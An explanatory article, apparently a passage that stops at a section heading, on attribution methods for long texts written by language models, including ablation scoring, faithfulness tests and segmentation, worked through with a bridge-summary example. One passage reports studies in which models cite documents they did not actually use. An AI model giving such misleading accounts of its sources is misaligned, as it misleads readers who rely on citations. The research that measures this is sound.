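# Automatic attribution methods for explaining long texts written by language models

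## How attribution explains a generated text

A large language model is a program that continues a text. People give it instructions, a question and often a set of documents, and it produces an answer, a summary or a report. A sentence in a summary may come from one of the documents, from something the model learned in training, or from a sentence the model wrote a moment earlier, and the finished text gives little sign of which. Attribution methods try to tell these cases apart. They give each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to a given piece of the generated text. Some methods score features inside the model instead.

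Researchers first built attribution methods for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Long texts are harder to explain because of how language models write them.

### Writing one token at a time

A model processes text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of about 75 English words per 100 tokens, so a 500-word report has roughly 670 tokens.

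A model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text that fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. Several current models have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of them, lists a limit of 128,000 output tokens, which is roughly 96,000 words, including any hidden reasoning.

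To generate text, the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The process then repeats with an input one token longer.

Call the prompt x (the instructions, question and documents together) and the response y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

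log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each term is the log probability of one token, given the prompt and every response token before it. Since probabilities are at most 1, each term is zero or negative, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable response.

Each generated token appears in this formula once to the left of the bar, as an output, and then to the right of the bar in every later term, as an input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model produces "noir", it draws on both "black" in the prompt and its own earlier output, "Le chien est". The tokens that the model has already written are called the generated prefix.

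### An example with a bridge

A small constructed example makes the later steps easier to follow. Suppose a model receives three short documents:

- Inspection report: "Inspectors examined the Mill Street Bridge in March. They found rust on six steel beams."
- Repair budget: "The city has set aside $2 million for the bridge this year. Replacing one beam costs $400,000."
- Bus notice: "During the bridge repairs, route 14 will run over Harbor Road. It will skip two stops on Mill Street."

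In reply to a request for a summary, the model writes four sentences:

1. Inspectors found rust on six beams of the Mill Street Bridge.
2. This year's budget of $2 million will pay for five new beams.
3. One of the six will therefore have to wait.
4. Bus route 14 will run over Harbor Road during the repairs.

Sentences 1 and 4 each restate a document. The five in sentence 2 appears in none of the documents and comes from dividing $2 million by $400,000. Sentence 3 depends on that five. A model could in principle redo the division, but here it takes the number from sentence 2, which is already in the generated prefix when sentence 3 begins.

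### From a text to a score

Before scoring, a program or a person has to cut the text into segments, such as words, sentences or paragraphs. An input segment that can receive a score is called a source. In the bridge example, the sources might be the three documents or the six sentences inside them. The target span is the part of the output being explained, and it can be anything from one token ("five") to the whole summary.

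The most direct way to find out whether a source mattered is ablation, which means removing or masking the source to see how the score of the target span changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) deletes the source's tokens from the input. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) lets users substitute something comparable. Its example takes a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and replaces the whole city name with Seattle. Altering only the token "Palm" could leave the name of a city that does not exist, and the score might then change because the input is odd rather than because the information is missing.

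An attribution method must also define what to measure after the input is altered. Fixed-response scoring measures the probability the model assigns to the original response, word for word, given the altered input. The model generates no new text. If the target is only part of the response, the score uses only the probabilities of the tokens in that part, and everything the model wrote before it stays in the input.

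In this example, the target span is "five new beams" in sentence 2, and each word counts as one token. The model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented, like the rest of the example). Their natural logarithms are −0.51, −0.69 and −0.11, which sum to −1.31. The same three words are then scored again with the sentence "Replacing one beam costs $400,000" deleted. Without the price, "five" is hard to guess, and its probability falls to 0.1. The other two probabilities don't change, because "new" and "beams" are easy to guess once "five" is in the prefix. The sum falls by 1.79 to −3.10, and this drop is the attribution score of the deleted sentence. Deleting the bus notice would hardly change the sum, so its score would be close to zero.

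Miglani and colleagues add up the terms, whereas *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides the total by the number of tokens. Both methods rank the sources for a single target span in the same order. The choice matters when comparing scores across spans, because a long sentence has more terms that can decrease.

Fixed-response scoring requires the model's probabilities, but some commercial services return only text. For those services, Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the model write a new response to the altered input and measure how similar it is to the original response. This is a workable substitute, but Nguyen points out that it measures something different. If the price of a beam is removed from the input, the model might write a different second sentence. That would show what the model does without the price, which is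 not quite the same as how much the price raised the probability of the original sentence.

### One output or several hundred

A spam filter has one output, its score for an email, and attribution measures how much each word raised or lowered that score. Fixed-response scoring extends this case to longer outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that when the response has length one, the score is the log probability that researchers already use to explain text classifiers. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out that every generation step is a classification over the vocabulary, so any method that explains a classifier can also explain one generated token.

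A full token-by-token explanation has too many scores for anyone to read. A 500-word report involves about 670 of these small classifications, so with 40 sentences in the prompt, the explanation has 26,800 scores, not counting the effect of generated tokens on one another. The scores have to be grouped, but the obvious unit, the sentence, is often too coarse. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAQuer* that sentences typically contain several facts and that a reader may want to check only one of them. Sentence 2 of the bridge summary, for example, gives both the size of the budget and the number of beams it will buy. The size of the budget comes directly from one sentence of the budget document, while the number of beams depends on both sentences.

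A common shortcut for scoring a group of target tokens is to add up each token's direct links to the prompt and ignore its links to the generated prefix. Walker and Ewetz object that this discards the intermediate steps. For sentence 3 of the bridge summary, the shortcut could miss the price of a beam entirely, because the price influenced that sentence only through the "five" in sentence 2.

### What led to a sentence and what supports it

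An ablation score measures what led the model to write certain words. It doesn't measure whether those words are true or whether a document supports them. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that two research fields were using "attribution" in these different senses. Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the output, while corroborative attribution identifies sources that support it. Worledge and colleagues mostly considered training data as the cause, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the documents in a prompt. Plainer names for the two are "influencing evidence" and "supporting evidence".

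Often the same passage both leads the model to write a sentence and shows that the sentence is true, as the inspection report does for sentence 1 of the bridge summary. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a passage may support a sentence without having led to it. A model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" along with a document that contains the answer, and it writes that the capital is Berlin. The document supports the sentence, but the model may have known the answer from training and written it without using the document. In that case, deleting the document barely changes the probability of "Berlin", and an accurate attribution score is near zero. The answer looks the same either way, so readers can't tell from the text whether the model used the document.

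A passage can also influence a sentence without supporting it. Suppose the bridge summary had ended with "The city is cancelling route 14." No document supports this, but the sentence presumably came from the bus notice, and deleting the notice would make the sentence much less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use misreadings like this to explain the value of influence scores, which lead to the passage the model got wrong even when a search for support finds nothing.

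When a model cites sources for its own sentences, it may cite a document it did not use. Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of the citations they tested did not reflect real use of the cited document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more tightly controlled version of the test on a much smaller model. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited, then ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him; after the change, it cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14% to 15% of sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third set, and 3% on questions about web pages. These rates measure how easily a citation moves, not how often a model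 writes from memory, but they are a good reason not to assume that a plausible citation shows which document influenced the sentence.

Even researchers who can look inside a model have difficulty telling whether it drew an answer from memory or from the prompt. Knowing that a document was in the training data is not enough because, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) notes, a model may still read a familiar document from the prompt. It may also recall similar training text when the document is new. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by building pairs of examples in which only one source, the prompt or stored knowledge, can supply the answer. In ordinary use, a document and the model's memory may support the same answer, so *Context or Knowledge* (2026) treats "where did this answer come from?" and "does the document support it?" as separate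 questions.

### Three choices, and who makes them

Every attribution method depends on choices about how to divide the output, what can receive credit, and how to compute that credit. Changing any one of these choices changes what the scores measure.

Attribution methods can credit more kinds of things than those in the bridge example. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score parts of the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) scores features inside the model, then adds up the scores of those that activate on each paragraph of a long prompt.

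In automatic explanation, the designers of a method make all three choices in advance and software applies them to every text. In user-guided explanation, a person picks the passage to explain, or redraws the segments that receive scores, and software does the computing. One automatic method and two user-guided ones, the second from Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, divide the work like this:

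| Choice | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Hirsch and colleagues | Boyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What part of the output to explain | The whole response, or a span that someone marks | Words that the reader highlights | A yes-or-no property of the answer, which the user defines |
| What may receive credit | Sentences of the context, which software separates | Passages of the source documents, which software locates | Segments of the input, which the user can redraw |
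| How to compute it | Ablate random sets of sentences and rescore the original response | Prompt a language model, or compare internal representations of the two texts | Remove random sets of segments and collect new answers |

The automatic and user-guided approaches overlap. The first method in the table runs automatically but accepts a span that a person has marked. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score whole sentences first, then split a few sentences, chosen by a fixed rule or by the user, into phrases. Of the two user-guided methods, the one by Hirsch and colleagues searches for text that supports the highlighted words, while the one by Boyle and colleagues measures what influenced the answer, so a good result for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

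## What a score measures and how it is tested

Two attribution methods can give the same source very different scores without either being wrong, because the scores may measure different things. Nguyen proposes that researchers state five choices alongside any set of attribution scores, and calls the five together an Attribution Contract:

- the model score, which is the number that the method explains, such as a token's probability or log probability;
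- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input;
- the target output, from a single token to the whole response;
- the generation process, which may run from left to right or, in diffusion language models, fill in blanks over several passes;
- the features eligible for credit, such as the prompt alone or the prompt plus the generated prefix.

The translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir" shows what difference these choices make. Someone could ask at least three questions about it:

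| Question | Model score | What stays fixed | Eligible for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: what helped the model predict "noir"? | Log probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-only: which prompt words explain "noir"? | Log probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Whole-span: which prompt words explain the sentence? | Summed log probabilities of all four words | The generated words | The prompt |

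In the local version, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which is correct because those three words narrow down what can come next. In the prompt-only version, the credit moves to "black", although the model, method and score are the same. The generated words are still in the input and still affect the prediction, but they can't receive credit because the method never varies them. In the whole-span version, "dog" should matter too, because "chien" is now part of the target.

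### Credit for the model's own words

Readers can easily mistake the local version of the score for the prompt-only one. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and illustrates it with a summary that contains an invented fact. To find out where the fact came from, an engineer runs an attribution method on the invented word, with the source document and the unfinished summary as input. The method assigns nearly all the credit to the few words just before it, and the engineer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

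In fluent text, the preceding words help predict almost any word, so high scores for those words don't rule out a document's influence. In the bridge example, "The city is" could get most of the local credit for "cancelling" in the false sentence "The city is cancelling route 14", even if the model was misreading the bus notice. To measure the notice's influence, the engineer has to hold the summary fixed up to that word and give credit only to the documents. These prompt-only scores can help the engineer find a particular passage to reword or remove, while the local scores are more useful for examining how the model continues its own text.

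Nguyen measured how large the effect is with Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and software can change those numbers gradually. The gradient is the rate at which the model score changes as one of them changes. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline (here, embeddings made of zeros), moves in a straight line to the real embeddings and averages the gradient along the way. For input number i, the attribution is

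Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the real input, x⁰ is the baseline, f is the model score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over some number of steps. A toy model that multiplies two inputs makes a good example. With inputs 2 and 3 and a baseline of zero, the output is 6, and the method gives each input a score of 3.

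The experiment used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, to generate answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. In the local version, the generated prefix received 29% of the credit on average (counting negative scores by their size), the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, 10%. The other 36% went to template tokens, which separate the parts of a chat, and much of that went to the marker that opens the input and carries no content. If these scores are read as an explanation in terms of the prompt, the model's own words get more weight than the question.

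Making the prefix ineligible removed its 29% and also reordered the prompt tokens. The two orderings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

Changing only the model score had a similar effect. Nguyen compared a token's probability, its log probability and its logit, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. The correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, with the lowest between probability and log probability. These two rankings can differ even though taking a logarithm never changes which of two probabilities is larger. The gradient of a probability equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability itself, which changes along the path from the baseline, so the two scores weight parts of the path differently.

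No single score is right. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain one token's logit, the whole distribution over possible next tokens, or the model's confidence. When a model translates a line of Dante that has many reasonable English versions, explaining one token's logit covers only one arbitrary choice of wording, while explaining the whole distribution credits the Italian phrase that makes all those wordings plausible.

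Nguyen's percentages come from short answers, and there is no reason to expect the same split in a long report. By the last sentence of a 500-word text, the prefix has more than 600 tokens and may be longer than the prompt. The prefix's share could well be larger there. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning text gets a larger share of the credit as it grows longer.

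### Tests that remove parts of the input

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's response to compare the scores with, so most tests of faithfulness remove the sources that a method scored highly and check whether the original response becomes less probable. Nguyen adds that the test should vary only the eligible features and measure the same model score that the method was meant to explain.

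The simplest such test is the log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues define for the k highest-scoring sources:

drop = log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the top k sources)

For "five new beams" in the bridge example, with k = 1, a method that ranks the price of a beam first gets a drop of 1.79, and one that ranks the bus notice first gets a drop close to zero. The test depends only on which sources are in the top k, so a method can do well even if its scores for the other sources are meaningless.

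Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a stricter test, the linear datamodeling score. The tester removes random sets of sources and predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose a method gives the price sentence a score of 1.8, the budget sentence 1.5 and the sentence about rust 0.1, and the tester tries four combinations:

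| Sentences left in | Predicted: sum of scores | Actual log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Price and budget | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| Price and rust | 1.9 | −3.3 |
| Budget and rust | 1.6 | −3.1 |
| Rust only | 0.1 | −3.4 |

The predicted order matches the actual order except that the second and third rows have changed places, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

A deletion curve tests the whole ranking. The tester removes sources from the highest attribution score to the lowest and records the score of the original response after each removal, on a scale from 1 (full input) to 0 (everything removed). If the ranking is good, the curve falls early, so a smaller area under it is better. With four sources, the curve might run 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0, which gives an area of 0.24. Removing the same sources in the opposite order might give 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0, with an area of 0.76. Researchers call this area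 RISE, after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and puts the sources back, starting with the highest-scoring, so a larger area is better.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also takes their size into account. At each step, it adds a penalty to the response score r, equal to the gap between r and the share of credit a that belongs to the sources still in place:

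r + |r − a|

Suppose a method gives the four sources in the first curve 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the credit. The remaining shares are then 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, which match the curve exactly, so there is no penalty and MAS is also 0.24. A second method might rank the sources in the same order but give each almost exactly a quarter of the credit. Its RISE is still 0.24, but its MAS is about 0.5 because it gave the most important source far too little credit.

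These tests vary between studies. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks individual tokens in 20 steps, replacing them with the end-of-text token. It also prevents the curve from rising, which hides any case where masking a token made the response more probable. Walker and Ewetz mask whole sentences. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that read both images and text, averages the log probability over the response's tokens and converts it back to a probability before drawing the curve. These differences make scores from different papers hard to compare. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, a simple method that masks one piece of the prompt at a time has a RISE of 0.305 in Walker and Ewetz's results and 0.249 in *DeltaTrace*, both with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two studies masked different units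 and used different numbers of examples.

### Tests with a known answer

A tester can also plant the evidence in the prompt. Typically, the tester hides a few sentences in a long filler text, each pairing a key with a number, and asks the model for the numbers that go with certain keys. The tester then checks how much of the planted text the method ranks near the top. Pan and colleagues rank only the input tokens and define the recovery rate as the fraction of relevant tokens that score in the top 10%. If the planted sentences have 40 tokens and 10 of them are in the top 10%, the rate is 25%. Liang and colleagues use a stricter version for questions that combine several facts, counting an example only if the method finds every fact.

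Planted evidence works best when the model can get the answer only from the planted sentence, as with an arbitrary number placed in filler text. If the sentence states a well-known fact, such as the capital of Germany, the model may answer from its training instead, and a method that correctly gives the sentence no credit would lose points.

Walker and Ewetz tested attribution by inserting the distractor "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. They measured attribution coverage, the fraction of needed sentences that receive a reasonable share of the credit. With n needed sentences, an equal share is 1/n, and a sentence counts as covered if its share is between half and one and a half times that. For three needed sentences, the range is from 1/6 to 1/2. If they receive 60%, 25% and 5% of the credit and the distractors get the other 10%, only the second sentence is covered,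 so coverage is 1/3. The upper limit assumes that needed sentences matter about equally, which is plausible for short arithmetic problems but less so for a report in which one document supplies most of the facts.

None of these tests can show that a source supports a statement. For supporting evidence, researchers often use a natural language inference model, a program that reads two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first text would be the passage and the second the generated sentence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) drops the "neither" option and turns the other two outputs, z_ent and z_con, into a single number:

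entailment score = exp(z_ent) / (exp(z_ent) + exp(z_con))

Outputs of 3 for entailment and 0 for contradiction give a score of 0.95. Dropping the third option makes the score easy to use, but the score could mislead when a passage is irrelevant. The bus notice neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about rust, yet the formula still gives it a score between 0 and 1.

That paper applies the formula to influence rather than support. It has the model write one new text from only the top-scoring sentences and another from everything except those sentences, then checks whether each new text entails the original sentence. The larger the gap between the two results, the better the attribution. The paper notes a complication: the model can produce plausible text from memory even after the sentences are removed.

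### When the tests disagree

Completeness is a different sort of test, because it involves no ranking. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model score for the real input and the model score for the baseline:

Σᵢ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁰)

In the toy model above, the two scores of 3 add up to 6, which is the whole change in the output. If they had added up to 4.5, the missing 1.5 would be a residual of 25%.

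Integrated Gradients is complete in theory as long as the model score changes smoothly along the path. OLMoE breaks this condition because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, the router can switch experts, which makes the output jump. A jump has no gradient, so the method misses it. In Nguyen's test on 60 of the questions, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so more steps did not reliably reduce it. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200.

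By this standard, the original scores are unusable. But when Nguyen removed the top-ranked tokens in order, the ranking beat random orderings on 91% of the target tokens, and on 78% in the insertion test. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with the quality of the ranking (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Beating a random order is a weak test, but it shows that a ranking can have some value even when its scores fail the completeness test.

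A method can also find more of the evidence and still do worse on RISE, where lower is better. The DeltaTrace method compares the original prompt with one in which all the sources are masked, and its scores add up to the measured difference by design. In a test where the model had to look up eight planted keys, the tenth of tokens that DeltaTrace scored highest contained 13.6% of the evidence, against 7.7% for FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues. But DeltaTrace had a RISE of 0.429, against 0.352 for FlashTrace. With two keys instead of eight, DeltaTrace was slightly worse on RISE and clearly better on MAS. These RISE results are exceptions, since DeltaTrace had the best RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks with that model. Still, a single test on a single task could have favored either method.

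Recovery depends only on the planted sentences, while RISE responds to any token that makes the full response more probable, so the two scores can disagree. Scores also depend on how a method spreads its credit. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that gives some credit to many words, and it scored slightly worse than others in insertion tests. The paper attributes this to small amounts of noise, which change the order of words whose scores are nearly equal. The method did better on a measure that uses the whole distribution of scores, though that measure comes from the same paper.

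The best test depends on how the scores will be used. A reader who will open the three top-ranked passages needs the order to be right. When software adds token scores into paragraph totals, the sizes of the scores must also be right, so MAS is more informative than RISE for that use.

### What complete scores cannot tell

Completeness can be a weakness in an attribution method. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who sees only a complete method's scores and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one feature increased a little. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

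A complete method's scores add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the actual input. The baseline can be far from the input, so the scores may not answer the user's question, which is about what happens near the input. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give the input x = 1 a score of 1 for both functions, even though f is rising at x = 1 and g is falling.

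The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get on its own.
- The feature can vary over a range around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

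Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognizes one behavior (say, rising) and sensitivity the probability that they correctly recognize the other (falling), each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit. In theory, Integrated Gradients meets the first two conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

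This result concerns the worst case, so the scores might still work for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and both methods again performed close to chance. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tables, but on images every method they tried was about as good as chance. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which most methods give correct answers. The plain gradient is also reliable for very small changes to the input.

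For long texts, the theorem is mainly a warning against using Integrated Gradients scores to predict what an edit would do, and it is a much weaker objection to ablation. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a passage that is either present or absent has only two. Someone who wants to know what happens without the passage can also delete it and run the model, which is close to their recommendation to decide exactly what the question is and then query the model repeatedly. Nguyen points out that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE because the method isn't complete there, though lacking completeness is hardly an advantage.

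### Is ablated text a fair test?

Like changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast", removing text can lower the score just because the resulting input is odd. Models learn from ordinary writing, which doesn't have gaps or rows of end-of-text tokens in place of sentences.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that the test result can depend heavily on how the tester removes words. In its example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an attribution method picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score is 0.72 when the tester deletes all the other words and 0.50 when there is no text at all, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If the tester instead fills the gaps with words from other texts, producing "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

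Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with filler on seven models and four English classification tasks. They judged an explanation by how often its words preserved more of the signal than random words did. In the most extreme case, explanations based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens) beat random words 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with filler. The choice between deletion and filler changed the overall verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. Deletion usually gave the more favorable result on short texts, but filler did on long movie reviews for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while filler keeps its length.

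Basu and Chakraborty's own reply to the objection, one of several, is to compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size, since deleting random words damages the input too. An explanation that only benefits from the damage will do no better than chance. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method that they tested with deletion, the explanation did worse than random words, which a raw score would not have shown. The objection applies less to Nguyen's 91% and 78% because they are also comparisons with random orders.

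Another option is to replace the removed words with more natural text. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz tested, has a second language model predict the replacements. These may add new information, and the score would then reflect that information as well as the loss of the original words.

A third reply is to change the model. F-Fidelity trains it further on damaged inputs before the test, so that such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a different model from the one people are using. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, goes further and makes training part of the definition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of removing text, and the model must have been trained on inputs with text removed. This answers the objection, but only people who train their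 own models can do it.

It is not clear how serious the problem is for long documents. Basu and Chakraborty studied classification, cut off their inputs at 512 tokens and removed single tokens, which usually leaves nonsense. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text, so the damage is probably smaller, but it isn't always zero. If a tester deletes "Inspectors examined the Mill Street Bridge in March" from the bridge report, the next sentence still begins with "They", and nothing shows who "they" are. Part of the deleted sentence's score may come from that confusion.

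## How the generated text is divided into segments

Automatic methods divide a response by a fixed rule, and the rule decides how much text each score covers. If the model writes the bridge summary as a single paragraph, six common rules give these results:

| Rule | Segments in the bridge summary | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One segment per token | 43, if each word is one token | Breaks up names and numbers |
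| One segment per sentence | 4 | Puts two claims in one segment |
| Cut at blank lines | 1 | Follows the layout, not the content |
| Cut at transition words | 1, because the summary has none | Treats filler words as new steps |
| Atomic facts | About 6 | Changes the wording |
| Topics, with a length check | 1 | Misplaces boundaries |

### Cutting by characters and layout

Tokens are the smallest units available. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores the context separately for each token of the response, which suits a question about a single name or date. But if "400,000" is three tokens, the reader gets three sets of scores for one number. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) groups tokens into words at spaces and punctuation marks and explains only the first token of each word, because the model already has the start of the word when it predicts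 the rest.

Programs split text into sentences mostly by cutting after full stops and question marks. A crude program would cut "Mill St. Bridge" in two, but a good one checks for common abbreviations. Sentences with several claims, such as sentence 2 of the summary, are a harder problem.

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and they tend to put blank lines between steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits both the notes and the final answer at these blank lines. If the notes have more than 100 steps, the program merges neighboring steps until 100 segments remain, so 140 steps become 60 single steps and 40 pairs. It chooses which steps to merge so that the segments are as even in length as possible. The merging doesn't depend on what the steps are about, so the end of one calculation can land in the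 same segment as the start of another. The segments also depend on the model's formatting style. If the model had put a blank line after each sentence of the bridge summary, the same words would make four segments instead of one.

Reasoning text also contains words that often signal a change of direction. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, start a new segment wherever a blank line comes before one of these expressions:

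- "Wait", "Alternatively", "However" or "Another"
- "Not sure", "Going back", "Backtrack" or "Trace back"
- "But wait", "But alternatively" or "But just to"

Suppose the model had written notes for the bridge summary that read "$2 million divided by $400,000 is five", then a blank line, then "Wait, the inspectors found six rusty beams." The rule would sensibly separate the division from the comparison, but it would miss a change of subject that began with "The bus".

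Wang and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier one that included plain "But", "Hmm" and "Hmmm". They dropped these words because small models often use them as filler. On one collection of reasoning texts, the earlier list produced an average of 33.5 segments per text, and the new list produced 22.5. They then used each list to pick out important segments and trained a small model on those. When the model always chose its most probable token, accuracy was 51.5% with the earlier list and 46.9% with the new one. When it sampled at random, accuracy was nearly the same (51.5% and 51.7%). They suggest that the earlier list worked well here because stronger models wrote these texts and used less filler. If so, a keyword list needs checking against each model whose text it will divide. Their study scores segments as causes of the final answer rather than as passages to explain, but the same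 rule for dividing text works for both purposes.

### Cutting by meaning

An atomic fact is a short statement that contains one piece of information. FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues for checking long texts, popularized this unit. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, and a checker then looks for support for each one. Sentence 2 of the bridge summary would be split into "This year's budget is $2 million" and "This year's budget will pay for five new beams."

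This separates the two claims, but neither statement is what the model wrote. Fixed-response scoring needs the original tokens, so software has to match each fact to words in the summary. Both facts use the words "This year's budget", so adding the facts' scores would count those words twice. Rewriting can also lose a connection. "One rusty beam will have to wait" is a fair version of sentence 3, but it omits "therefore", which marked the sentence as a conclusion.

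*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original words and uses a dependency parser, which identifies which words in a sentence depend on which others. Its example is a sentence about a company that earned one million dollars in 2012 and two million in 2013. To explain the word "one", the method finds the nearest verb above it in the parse tree, "earned", and collects the words that depend on that verb. It then drops "two million dollars" and "2013", which belong to the other fact. The combined evidence for the remaining words becomes the evidence for "one".

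Ding and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which people had labeled the passage that supports each part of an answer. With the parser, the method found the right passage more often than both GPT-4 and an earlier method that compares averages of the model's internal representations. Without the parser, it did about as well as that earlier method. The parser would not help with sentence 2 of the bridge summary. Both claims depend on the verb "pay" and no "and" separates them, so the program would collect the whole sentence.

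For long reports, a topic may be a more useful unit than a fact. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett, 2026) numbers the sentences and asks a model to return only the numbers where a new topic starts, so the model cannot alter the text. A program then joins segments under 50 words to a neighbor and asks the model to split segments over 500. In the bridge summary, a model would probably place a boundary before the sentence about the bus, giving segments of 32 and 11 words. The program would rejoin them because both are under 50 words.

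Mackenzie and colleagues scored segment boundaries from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched reference boundaries. On ten articles they had divided by hand, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38, and cutting after every five sentences scored 0.13. On articles made of unrelated Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 scored 0.29, while an older method that looks for drops in similarity between sentences scored 0.46. With messy documents, GPT-3.5 sometimes returned sentence numbers that followed a regular pattern and continued past the end of the text. The experiments date from August 2023, and current models probably make fewer such errors. Perfect agreement is still unlikely, because people also disagree about where a topic ends.

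### Choosing which words to explain

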